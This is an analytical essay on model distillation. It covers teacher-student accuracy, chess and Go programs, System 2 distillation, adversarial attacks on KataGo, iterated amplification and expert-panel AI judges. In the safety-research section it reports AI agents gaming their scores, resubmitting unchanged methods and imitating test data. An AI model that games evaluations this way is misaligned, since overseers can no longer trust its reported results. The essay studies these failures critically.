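Distillation does the slow reasoning during training so that the student model can answer quickly in use. The student's accuracy then depends on how closely it matches its teacher and how accurate the teacher is. Developers can measure the match on any question the teacher can answer, but they can measure the teacher's accuracy only where they know the right answers.

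### Agreement with the teacher and accuracy

Let a be the correlation between the student's answers and the teacher's, and b the correlation between the teacher's answers and the true outcomes. The student's own correlation with the outcomes, c, must then lie within this range:

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

As in the lens model equation, we can split both the student's answers and the outcomes into a part that follows the teacher's answers and a remainder. The parts that follow the teacher contribute ab. The remainders have sizes √(1 − a²) and √(1 − b²). They can range from perfect agreement to perfect opposition, so they add or subtract at most the product of their sizes.

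If a student has a correlation of 0.95 with a teacher whose accuracy is 0.6, the first term is 0.57 and the remainders can add or subtract 0.25, so the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.82. The range is wide because a correlation of 0.95 still leaves almost a tenth of the variation in the student's answers unexplained. If the teacher's accuracy is only 0.3, the lower limit falls just below zero, so a student with the same 0.95 correlation could be worthless.

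The student's accuracy within this range depends on what the copying left out. If the student reproduces everything in the teacher's answers except random noise, its accuracy is b/a, or 0.63, slightly better than the teacher's. Goldberg's models of clinicians gained a little accuracy in this way. To get close to 0.82, the student would also have to avoid copying some of the teacher's systematic errors. For example, an interviewer might prefer confident applicants for a job in which confident people do worse, and a student that sees only test scores could not copy that preference.

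A student model will be much less accurate than its teacher if it doesn't learn the cues that made the teacher accurate. For example, a nurse might rate infants' risk of infection mostly by their weight, which hardly predicts it, and slightly by their skin color, which predicts it well. A student trained to copy the nurse's ratings from charts that record only weight would reproduce most of the variation in those ratings but little of their accuracy.

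If a student model gives the same yes-or-no answer as its teacher on 95 of 100 leases, and the teacher is right on 80, the student is right on 75 to 85. Each of the five disagreements either corrects one of the teacher's mistakes or adds a new one.

In practice, closer agreement with the slow process also does not always improve a model's performance. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), which describes a program for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, reports that closer imitation did not translate directly into stronger play.

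### What a faithful copy requires

A student trained to minimize its squared error against the teacher's answer t learns to give E(t|x), the teacher's average answer for each combination of features x that the student can see. The ideal student's correlation with the teacher is the square root of the share of the variance in t that x explains.

That correlation falls below 1 if the teacher used information missing from x or answers the same question differently on different occasions. A real student may also do worse than the ideal one because its training lacked certain kinds of cases or its network cannot represent the teacher's rule. A faithful copy therefore has four requirements, each with a counterpart in human learning.

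| Requirement | What happens otherwise | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The student sees the cues the teacher used | It averages over whatever it cannot see | A trainee who reads only the charts cannot learn what a sick infant's skin looks like |
| The teacher answers similar cases similarly | The student needs many more examples to find the rule | Noisy feedback makes a rule hard to learn |
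| Training covers the cases of use | Nothing in training corrects the student's answers to the missing cases | The learning setting has to match the setting of use |
| The student has enough capacity | It settles for a simpler rule | Kahneman and Klein expect skill only in people "of sufficient talent" |

Missing cues can limit how closely a student model matches its teacher. If the teacher gives equal weight to two unrelated cues and the student sees only one, the correlation between their judgments cannot exceed 0.71, however long the student trains. Inconsistency in the teacher's judgments does less harm, because the noise averages out over enough examples.

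Meeting all four requirements does nothing to make the teacher right: as a approaches 1, c simply approaches b.

### Search as the teacher

Board games show how a teacher can keep improving. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the cycle that AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, uses to learn Go, chess and shogi. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then explores possible continuations, concentrating mainly on promising moves, and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

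Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search finds that A loses several stones a few moves later, and it ends up spending 70% of its effort on B. Training then moves the network's probability for B toward 70%. In similar positions, the network now suggests B immediately, so the search can start from a better move and look further ahead.

The search improves on the network's move choices, and training distills those improvements back into the network. Expert Iteration, which played the board game Hex, and AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, introduced this cycle in 2017. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) explains that the network's training targets for moves come from the search, and its targets for estimating who will win come from the results of finished games.

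Those results make board games unusually safe for distillation. The rules decide the winner regardless of what the network and the search predicted, so a mistake they share can show up as a lost game. The lease-reading model in the first section has no such check. Even in games, the process is delicate because the network and the search learn from each other. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that slight overfitting can upset the training, and that stable, strong play took many games and considerable tuning.

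### Chess without search

After training, developers can remove the search and see how much of the search's skill the network has kept. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess, using the search program Stockfish 16 as a separate teacher. For the positions in 10 million online games, they had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They then trained networks to predict the estimates. To play, a network rates every legal move and picks the best, without looking ahead.

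The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have memorized most of the solutions.

The gap between the model without search and programs that search was much clearer when programs played each other. This table gives ratings from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned by playing itself, as AlphaZero did.

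| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Student network, and Stockfish as its teacher | 2299 | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |

In each row, search adds more than 400 rating points. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 412 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 points in 100 games. The student's rating was far higher against people than against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons: people resign lost games that a program would play on, the two groups of players may have ratings that are not comparable, and programs may exploit the student's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do.

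Larger networks played better, but with diminishing returns. A network with 9 million parameters had a rating of 2025, one with 136 million reached 2259, and doubling that size added only 40 points. Design also matters. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of similar size with a design adapted to chess, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), play better than theirs.

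The small networks trained on Stockfish's rating of every legal move solved 83.3% of the puzzles, while those trained only on the move it rated highest solved 65.7%. Much of the difference probably came from the first group having about 30 times as many training examples.

Some of the student's weaknesses come from missing information. For example, a chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The student is given only the current position, so it cannot detect that a repetition is coming, whereas Stockfish also has the earlier moves. No amount of training on single positions would fix this.

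The student also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish can distinguish a forced win in three moves from one in five, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded both as a 100% chance of winning. Because the distillation target left out this distinction, the student didn't learn to prefer the quicker win, and it sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To avoid this in games against people and online programs, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the student's top moves in these winning positions, so its play in those games was not entirely free of search.

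### Written reasoning

Language models can also search, in a sense, by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. System 2 distillation, a method introduced in 2024, tries to remove those steps. Its name comes from Kahneman's terms for fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The same model, in this case Llama-2-70B-chat, writes out its reasoning as the teacher and then, as the student, learns to give the final answer directly.

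The researchers used the teacher's consistency to decide which of its answers to keep, and did not use known correct answers for training. They asked the teacher each short question several times, kept the majority answer and discarded questions that had no majority. When the teacher judged which of two replies was better, they swapped the order of the replies and discarded the pair if the winner changed.

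| Task | Answering directly | Writing out steps | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of given words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Working out whether a coin is still heads up | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |

In the coin task, the student kept nearly all the benefit of a slower method that first rephrases the question. In the letter task, the student was right 98% of the time and its teacher 44.5%. The two must therefore have disagreed on more than half the questions, which makes the student a poor copy despite its accuracy. The task's rule is simple, and the teacher seems to have followed it often enough for the student to learn it without also learning the teacher's errors. Filtering the teacher's answers helped, since a student trained on unfiltered answers reached 87.5%.

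Two other methods also compressed well. One removes misleading hints from a question before answering it, and the student learned to resist such hints about as well as the teacher. The other judges replies by listing criteria, scoring each reply on every criterion and combining the scores, which takes five or six times as much computation as judging directly. The student judged directly and agreed with human experts more often than its teacher in all eight subject areas tested. For replies to math questions, agreement rose from 62% to 77%.

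Distillation did not work for step-by-step reasoning on grade-school math problems. The student did poorly even with 7,461 problems labeled with the teacher's majority answers. Only 57% of those answers were right, which probably contributed, but the student's limited capacity is the more likely obstacle. Each problem needs its own sequence of calculations, and each calculation depends on the one before, so there may be no single pattern to recognize. People have a similar limit. An accountant may spot a suspicious total at a glance but still has to add up the column.

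Another method removes the written steps gradually during training. This works much better than removing them all at once, but not as well as writing them out. *Boost, Disentangle, and Customize* (2025) applies the idea to programming, where a solution often has many parts that depend on each other. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models can probably handle more tasks without written steps.

Filtering by consistency keeps the mistakes a teacher makes consistently, a weakness that these results do not show. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a teacher usually answers 60 correctly, gives scattered answers to 20 and, for each of the other 20, usually repeats one wrong answer. The filter removes the questions with scattered answers, leaving 80 training targets, a quarter of which are repeated mistakes. The removed questions are also the ones the teacher found most confusing, so the student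 gets no practice on them.

### Learning from the results of actions

A developer can avoid copying a teacher's mistakes by training on outcomes instead of the teacher's answers, wherever a simulation can produce those outcomes. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) cites Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expert intuition and describes an openly available model designed for what it calls machine intuition. The model, also named Bongard, reads a description of a situation and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability without writing any reasoning. It answers a short request in about 36 milliseconds.

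Its training had three stages. In the first, the model learned from 27 million judgments, many with exact answers computed by a program. Where no exact answer was available, Ding and colleagues used answers from teacher models, filtered for consistency.

The second stage taught the model to treat differently worded versions of a question alike. Accuracy on new rephrasings rose from 75.7% to 85.9%, but the model became more overconfident on outside tests, where the average gap between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies grew from 0.12 to 0.15.

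In the third stage, the model practiced in 29 simulated environments, including games, business scenarios and computer tasks. In each situation, the program tried every permitted action and recorded what followed or, where possible, calculated the result exactly. If an action succeeded in 70 of 100 simulated continuations, the model learned to give it a 70% chance of success. Accuracy on a fixed set of 16,992 questions about such situations rose from 50.6% to 64.8%.

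This training removes two of the main obstacles to learning from experience. Unlike the hiring manager's records, Bongard's training data include the results of actions a sensible player would have avoided, and repeated trials average out much of the luck.

The improvement of 14 percentage points may not come entirely from outcomes, because the third stage also changed how the model reads questions and added other training data. A simulated outcome also depends on how the simulation continues after the action, so a chess move that wins against careless replies may lose against good ones. A business simulation, like the auditors' practice accounts, contains only what its designers thought of.

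### Positions that training seldom reaches

A model can fail on cases that its training left out, as Go programs have. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing itself and plays far better than people in ordinary games. Yet in 2023, researchers trained an opponent that beat a recent version of it in 97% of games. The opponent plays weakly in general but steers the game toward large circular groups of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe. Amateurs have no trouble with these positions, and human players have beaten strong programs by creating them.

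Go programs had shown trouble with unusual positions earlier. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an account of KataGo's development, describes a classic Go problem with shapes so strange that the programs of the time failed at it almost completely, although they were superhuman in normal play.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness. After each fix, they trained new opponents to look for remaining weaknesses.

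| Repair | Against earlier opponents | Against a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hand-picked circular positions to the training | Never lost to the original opponent | Lost 56% of games, even with a very deep search |
| Nine rounds of training against ever-better opponents | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 81% of games |
| Replacing the network's design with a transformer, the design behind language models | Still lost to circular attacks | Still lost to circular attacks |

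The opponent that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power that went into training the repaired program. The repairs helped somewhat, since finding a new weakness took more computing power, especially when the program searched deeply. But most of the reliable new attacks still used circular groups, with differences so small that a person would defend against them in the same way.

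Later work has reduced the problem but has not shown that it is solved. Ju and colleagues combined the older network design with parts of a transformer. In 24 recorded games from the original attack, the estimated chance of the attack succeeding fell from 70% to 24%. But in this test they did not train a new opponent against their network, and new opponents had defeated the earlier repairs. In 2026, KataGo moved to a transformer design. *Transformers Are Here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That would improve ordinary play, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also played at a professional level and still had the old weakness.

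Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself has little reason to build large circular groups, so they seldom appear in its training. A game's result can correct the network's errors only about positions that the game reaches. Deeper search is only a partial remedy, because it relies on the same network to judge the positions it finds. If the network rates a doomed group as safe, the search may do the same, and the next network then learns the mistake from the search.

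Developers can widen the training by starting games from varied positions instead of an empty board. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes Go-Exploit, a method that restarts games from positions that came up in earlier games or searches. Go-Exploit learned faster and played better than AlphaZero in Connect Four and on a small Go board. But because these positions come from the program's own play and search, the training may still miss shapes that neither would produce.

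Adding the missing cases isn't always enough. In the repeated rounds of attack and defense, 18% of the training games were against an opponent that used circular groups, yet KataGo still failed on slightly different ones because it hadn't learned the general principle. A person can explain to a beginner how to defend such a group in a few sentences, which is task information, but KataGo has to work out the principle from positions and results. Whether training covers a new case depends on how far the student generalizes, so counting similar-looking examples can give the wrong answer.

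Average performance can hide these failures. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* reports that closely matched card-playing programs differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, though each such test was run only once. A distilled lease-reading model might likewise agree with its teacher on 99% of ordinary leases but misread one rare clause every time. The mistake would barely affect the model's score on a random sample of leases, but a landlord who discovered it could make it common by putting the clause in every new lease. If people could gain from the model's errors, a developer should have someone search for such clauses before relying on it, and again after each repair.

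## Judging a target that no outcome can check

For many distillation targets, no outcome comparable to a lost game of Go exposes the teacher's mistakes. When developers train a model to copy a teacher's opinions about leases, news coverage or research plans, they have to judge those opinions by how the teacher formed them and how someone could discover an error in them.

### Four kinds of target

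| Target | Example | How an error comes to light | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or game result | A proof that a computer program checks step by step | The program rejects the proof | The proof may establish a different statement from the one people meant |
| Delayed real outcome | Whether a government wins an election | The event happens or doesn't | Luck, long delays and missing cases |
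| Verdict of a slow process | A person's answer after consulting many copies of a model | Someone inspects the steps or repeats the work with more effort | Mistakes that the process makes every time |
| Expert consensus | A panel's label for a news article | Another panel disagrees | Mistakes that all the experts share |

The table lists targets from easiest to hardest to check, which may differ from their order of accuracy. A careful panel of radiologists may label scans better than patchy hospital records do, but until some outcome arrives, nobody can tell whether the panel is careful or just confident.

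A developer can sometimes find an outcome to check a target against. Stockfish's estimates of a chess position come from a slow process, but anyone can test them by playing the position out. Courts eventually rule on a few disputed leases, and a developer can use those rulings to test a model's readings of similar leases.

### Why agreement is not validity

When a target is based on consensus, developers usually report how closely the judges agree. High agreement shows that the judges are measuring the same thing, but that thing may not be the truth.

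We can split each judge's ratings into three uncorrelated parts: the truth, errors that all the judges share, and errors unique to that judge. Suppose two panels of interviewers rate job applicants, and the interviewers in panel B all admire confidence, which has nothing to do with the job.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the truth | 80% | 20% |
| Variance due to shared errors | 0% | 60% |
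| Variance due to each judge's own errors | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation between two judges | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of one judge with the truth | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of a very large panel's average with the truth | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The two panels have identical agreement figures, though panel A's interviewers are twice as accurate. Adding interviewers makes panel A almost perfect but barely helps panel B, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between interviewers.

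Disagreement between experts is more informative than agreement. If two equally accurate judges' ratings correlate at only 0.3, and their errors aren't negatively correlated, neither judge's ratings can correlate above 0.55 with the truth. So a developer can reject a target because experts disagree about it, but needs a reason other than their agreement to accept one.

### Christiano's case for iterated amplification

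*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification as closely related to Expert Iteration, the cycle of search and training that produced a Hex-playing program, except that iterated amplification uses no external reward function. It therefore lacks the check that made distillation safe in board games, so the case for it has to rest on the process that produces the targets.

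In each round, a person works with many copies of the current model to oversee the next model, the student. Christiano's case depends on two features of this team. The first is that it is stronger than the student, because it can consult many copies and spend hours on a question that the student answers in a second. A weaker overseer might reward answers that only look good.

The other feature is that a person can inspect the team's work in small pieces. They can check whether clause 14 mentions the roof, and whether the answer about repairs follows from the replies to the subquestions, even though nobody can check an opinion on a whole portfolio of leases at a glance.

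The argument then proceeds by induction. If the starting model is trustworthy, and neither the teamwork nor the training spoils that, then the next model is trustworthy too, and so is the one after it. Any of these conditions could fail. Some questions may not divide into easier pieces, as when a nurse sees that a baby "looked funny". Klein's interviewers later broke that impression into signs, so a judgment that seems indivisible may still have parts, but finding them took a research project.

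For Christiano, a trustworthy model is mainly one that tries to do what the person wants, and only secondarily one that is always right. A model that misunderstands roofs but reports its doubts and accepts correction would still count as a success. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern accuracy, which even a sound argument that the overseer is honest would not establish.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, with which Christiano has no major disagreements, presents the approach as one of the most promising in AI safety. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critic objects that Christiano's answer to one difficulty tends to make another worse, and doubts that any concrete setup makes the whole scheme work. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues showed that the method can learn complex behavior efficiently in algorithmic environments, where a program can compute the right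 answers and check whether the training succeeded. Those experiments can't settle the dispute, which is about tasks where there is no way to check the answers.

### Amplifying reliability

A long chain of steps is likely to contain an error even when each step is reliable. If a team takes 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If three copies of the model vote on each step and their errors are independent, a step goes wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance that all 100 steps are right then rises to about 97%.

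The improvement depends on the copies making different mistakes. In this table, each copy is still right 99% of the time, but in some of the cases it gets wrong, all three copies give the same wrong answer.

| Share of errors common to all three copies | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One in ten | 88% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 37% |

Copies of one model had the same training, so they probably share many errors, like those that models repeated on every try in *Humanity's First Exam*. Voting can even make a wrong answer more likely. If each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three independent copies gets it wrong 65% of the time.

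Christiano's own 2016 proposal addresses a model that usually behaves well but has a small chance of acting against the person's interests. Three copies of the model discuss the question, and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves every proposal it finds acceptable, rather than voting for a single answer, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If each copy has a 1% chance of being bad, two or more are bad only about 0.03% of the time. The usual danger is therefore a single bad copy, and the scheme works to the extent that the two good copies can recognize each other's proposals as good.

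Repeating a calculation and taking the majority result works for ordinary computers because a calculation has one right answer. Suppose instead that a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy of an AI picks at random. The copies will rarely pick the same answer, and if those with good answers can't recognize other good ones, no vote will push the failure rate below 1%. Plans with many steps are harder still, because once the group takes the first step of one copy's plan, it depends on that copy to finish, unless the copies have worked out a plan they all understand. If a bad copy is much more capable than the others, it can also propose something whose flaws they can't see.

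Discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem, so greater reliability comes with some loss of capability. Suppose a round of ordinary amplification adds 5 points of ability and makes failures 10 times as common, while a round of reliability amplification removes 4 points and makes failures 100 times rarer. Two ordinary rounds and one reliability round would then raise ability by 6 points and leave the failure rate unchanged. Christiano considered a net gain like this quite plausible but not certain. He thought that if this kind of correction worked badly, cascading failures could defeat the attempt to build a powerful, trustworthy system out of weak ones.

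### Repeated rounds without an outside check

Suppose the person reading leases wrongly believes that a duty to repair "the structure" never covers the roof. The first student learns this belief from the person's answers. In the next round, the person asks 20 copies of that student, and all of them agree. The person feels more confident, although the 20 replies only repeat the original mistake.

This resembles one of Hogarth's wicked environments. The model learns from its teacher's verdicts, but a court will decide the tenant's case. More rounds give the model more practice and bring it into closer agreement with its teacher, but they don't correct the belief about roofs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the same danger in AI systems that do safety research. Even if no system sabotages the work, the results could look compelling and still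 contain critical errors that both people and AI systems miss. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had succeeded.

The best reply is that people can find errors without knowing the right answer, because false beliefs tend to contradict true ones. An accountant who gets different totals when adding a table by rows and by columns knows that something is wrong. If one copy of the model reports that the roof is the landlord's responsibility and another finds a ruling that treats a roof as part of the structure, the person has a contradiction to investigate. A stronger overseer can look for more contradictions, including in conclusions from earlier rounds. Mathematicians built reliable knowledge in roughly this way long before computers could check their proofs.

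This reply is convincing where several routes to an answer draw on different information. It is much weaker for a belief that affects every route, such as a shared idea of what makes research worthwhile. A developer using iterated amplification can also test each round on questions with known answers, and the reply gives no reason to skip those tests.

### Turning expert panels into AI judges

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) rely directly on expert consensus. They interview senior experts about concrete AI answers, using methods adapted from Klein's, and turn the experts' reasoning into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label a set of answers. A senior expert settles most disagreements, and a larger group settles the deepest ones, by majority vote if necessary. The developers then adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the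 settled labels. This is distillation in a loose sense, since the judge follows written standards and program steps, and the paper does not describe training a new model on the labels.

The first application is AI answers about the news. Goldfarb and colleagues measure agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If half the answers are neutral, two raters who agree on 86 of 100 have an alpha of about 0.72. The AI judge is scored with F1, which combines the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of true positives it finds.

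| Question about an answer | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | AI judge compared with the settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source does it cite? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Does a state control the source? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| If not, which way does it lean? | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Goldfarb and colleagues set 0.67 as the lowest acceptable alpha, and the experts' agreement on political lean fell just below that. Their agreement on state control and neutrality was above it, but the margins of error extend well below 0.67. The paper concludes that the AI judge matches expert consensus about as well as experts match each other. These figures can't confirm that, because alpha and F1 are different scales.

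In a further test, the AI judge was far better than two AI coding agents, which had written their own standards, at identifying sources the experts considered bad. But the agents had never seen the experts' labels or definitions, so the test shows that the judge learned what these experts want, not that the experts are right. Even with the experts' standards, the judge's ranking of whole answers by source quality correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' ranking.

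All five authors list an affiliation with Forum AI, which developed the method and plans some tasks for particular customers. The paper argues that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products and that independent, expert-based evaluators are needed. Forum AI would benefit if readers accepted this. The same reasoning suggests that someone outside Forum AI should repeat the validation. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that a different panel might produce different labels.

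They also write that intelligence analysis, medical diagnosis and some other fields arguably include important tasks that meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. They cite Shanteau's article in support but don't mention that Shanteau listed intelligence analysts among the poor performers.

The claim could still be true of some tasks. Shanteau listed photo interpreters among the experts who perform well, and analysts who identify vehicles in satellite images do similar work. Analysts who make short-term forecasts can learn from the results, and the Good Judgment Project showed that valid cues exist for political events up to a year away. But when analysts judge what a foreign leader intends, the leader may be hiding the cues, and the analysts may never find out the truth. So the claim is plausible for part of the job. You can't tell which part from an analyst's title or years of service, but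 you could by scoring analysts' past judgments task by task.

The conditions also fit the news application poorly. Someone could independently establish whether a government controls a newspaper, but no later event would prove a panel wrong about neutrality. A neutral answer could instead be defined as one that informed people across the political spectrum accept as fair. Their agreement would then be part of what neutrality means, and the important test would be whether a new panel with different politics gives the same labels.

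### AI systems as safety researchers

Two results from August 2026 show how much depends on the target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception or going along with a user's false beliefs, in small language models. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tried them and received scores on three to five standard tests. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that closed 60% of the gap to perfect behavior on two tests and none on a third scored zero.

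The best methods improved all ten behaviors, including on a test the agents never saw. In the seven cases with human ideas for comparison, the best AI method beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

That comparison favored the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 were equally good, the top score would exceed that method's true value by more than two and a half standard deviations of noise. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest, and conclude that agents can supply promising methods on a scale people can't match.

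Even with these measurable targets, monitoring detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the tests. Agents that optimized for a single test also produced methods that did not generalize.

The second result concerns choosing what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining models did no better than chance, and Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort.

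The labels are judgments. Ten researchers rated AI-written proposals, and nobody carried out the projects to see which turned out better. Each label is the preference of one researcher who reported strong confidence after discussing the proposals with a colleague. Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Keeping only confident judgments made after discussion raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores, including pairs written for different research questions, raised it further.

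Two researchers would agree about 77% of the time if each were right 87% of the time and their errors were independent. They could also agree that often because they share a taste unrelated to which projects succeed. The test therefore can't show whether a model that scores 60% has poor judgment or a different taste. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter pointed out that the researchers had discussed the proposals with each other and the models had not. The person who replied agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after discussion.

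Part of the gap arose because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Both they and the researchers had been instructed not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals were written for the same question, removing the question from view improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar divide in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* In their test, the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also cite analyses that put AI's ability to direct its own experimental research above a human expert baseline. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) observes that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, even if AI systems take over all the work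 of improving them.

These results mean that a developer who distilled the TASTE labels would get a fast copy of a few researchers' preferences. The copy might save those researchers time, but a high score would not mean it could predict which research will succeed. The results also don't prove that AI systems are bad at choosing research questions.

### A checklist for targets

A distillation target deserves trust to the extent that it meets the four requirements below. A developer can test each one on the teacher, and again on the student after training.

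| The target must... | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Be right where the truth is known | Held-back questions with known answers, which nobody used to build or tune the process | Whether harder questions are similar enough |
| Predict what happens later | Verdicts recorded now and scored against later outcomes, including for cases it would reject | Questions whose outcomes never arrive |
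| Depend on the features that matter | Altered cases, where one detail changes and the right response to the change is clear | Features that nobody thought to alter |
| Apply to the cases of use | Unfamiliar inputs mixed with ordinary ones, to see which the system flags | Kinds of unfamiliarity that nobody thought of |

How much we can learn from held-back questions depends partly on how many there are. If a process answers n questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So 300 correct answers rule out an error rate much above 1%, but even 1% would be far too high for a chain of 100 steps. The questions must also resemble those of interest, because a process that gets every rent figure in a lease right may still misread the terms on repairs.

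Waiting for later outcomes takes time, but developers can sometimes use outcomes that have already happened. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the communities' taste, particularly in turning a general direction into a concrete approach. Publication is a later outcome, but it mostly reflects what other researchers chose to do. Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This suggests that the agents were not simply ahead of their field, but the evidence again relies on expert opinion.

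Judgment can be tested without outcomes by altering a case and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Swapping "landlord" and "tenant" in a repair clause should reverse the answer, but changing the tenant's name should not affect it. In TASTE, reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which is a fault regardless of which proposal is better.

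When testing whether a system flags unfamiliar inputs, a developer has to count false alarms as well as misses. Suppose a system flags 90% of unfamiliar leases and 5% of ordinary ones, and 10 leases in 1,000 are unfamiliar. A lawyer would have to read about 59 flagged leases to find 9 unfamiliar ones, and the system would miss the tenth. The developer should also test cases built to fool the model, since KataGo failed to detect the danger in the positions that made it lose.

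A developer testing AI judgment of research proposals can easily arrange altered cases and unfamiliar inputs, but known answers are scarce. A funder could create some by paying for a random sample of projects, including ones the experts had ranked low, and then asking reviewers who don't know the rankings to compare the results. The reviewers would still be using judgment, but they would be judging finished work with data, which could show that the experts' predictions were wrong.
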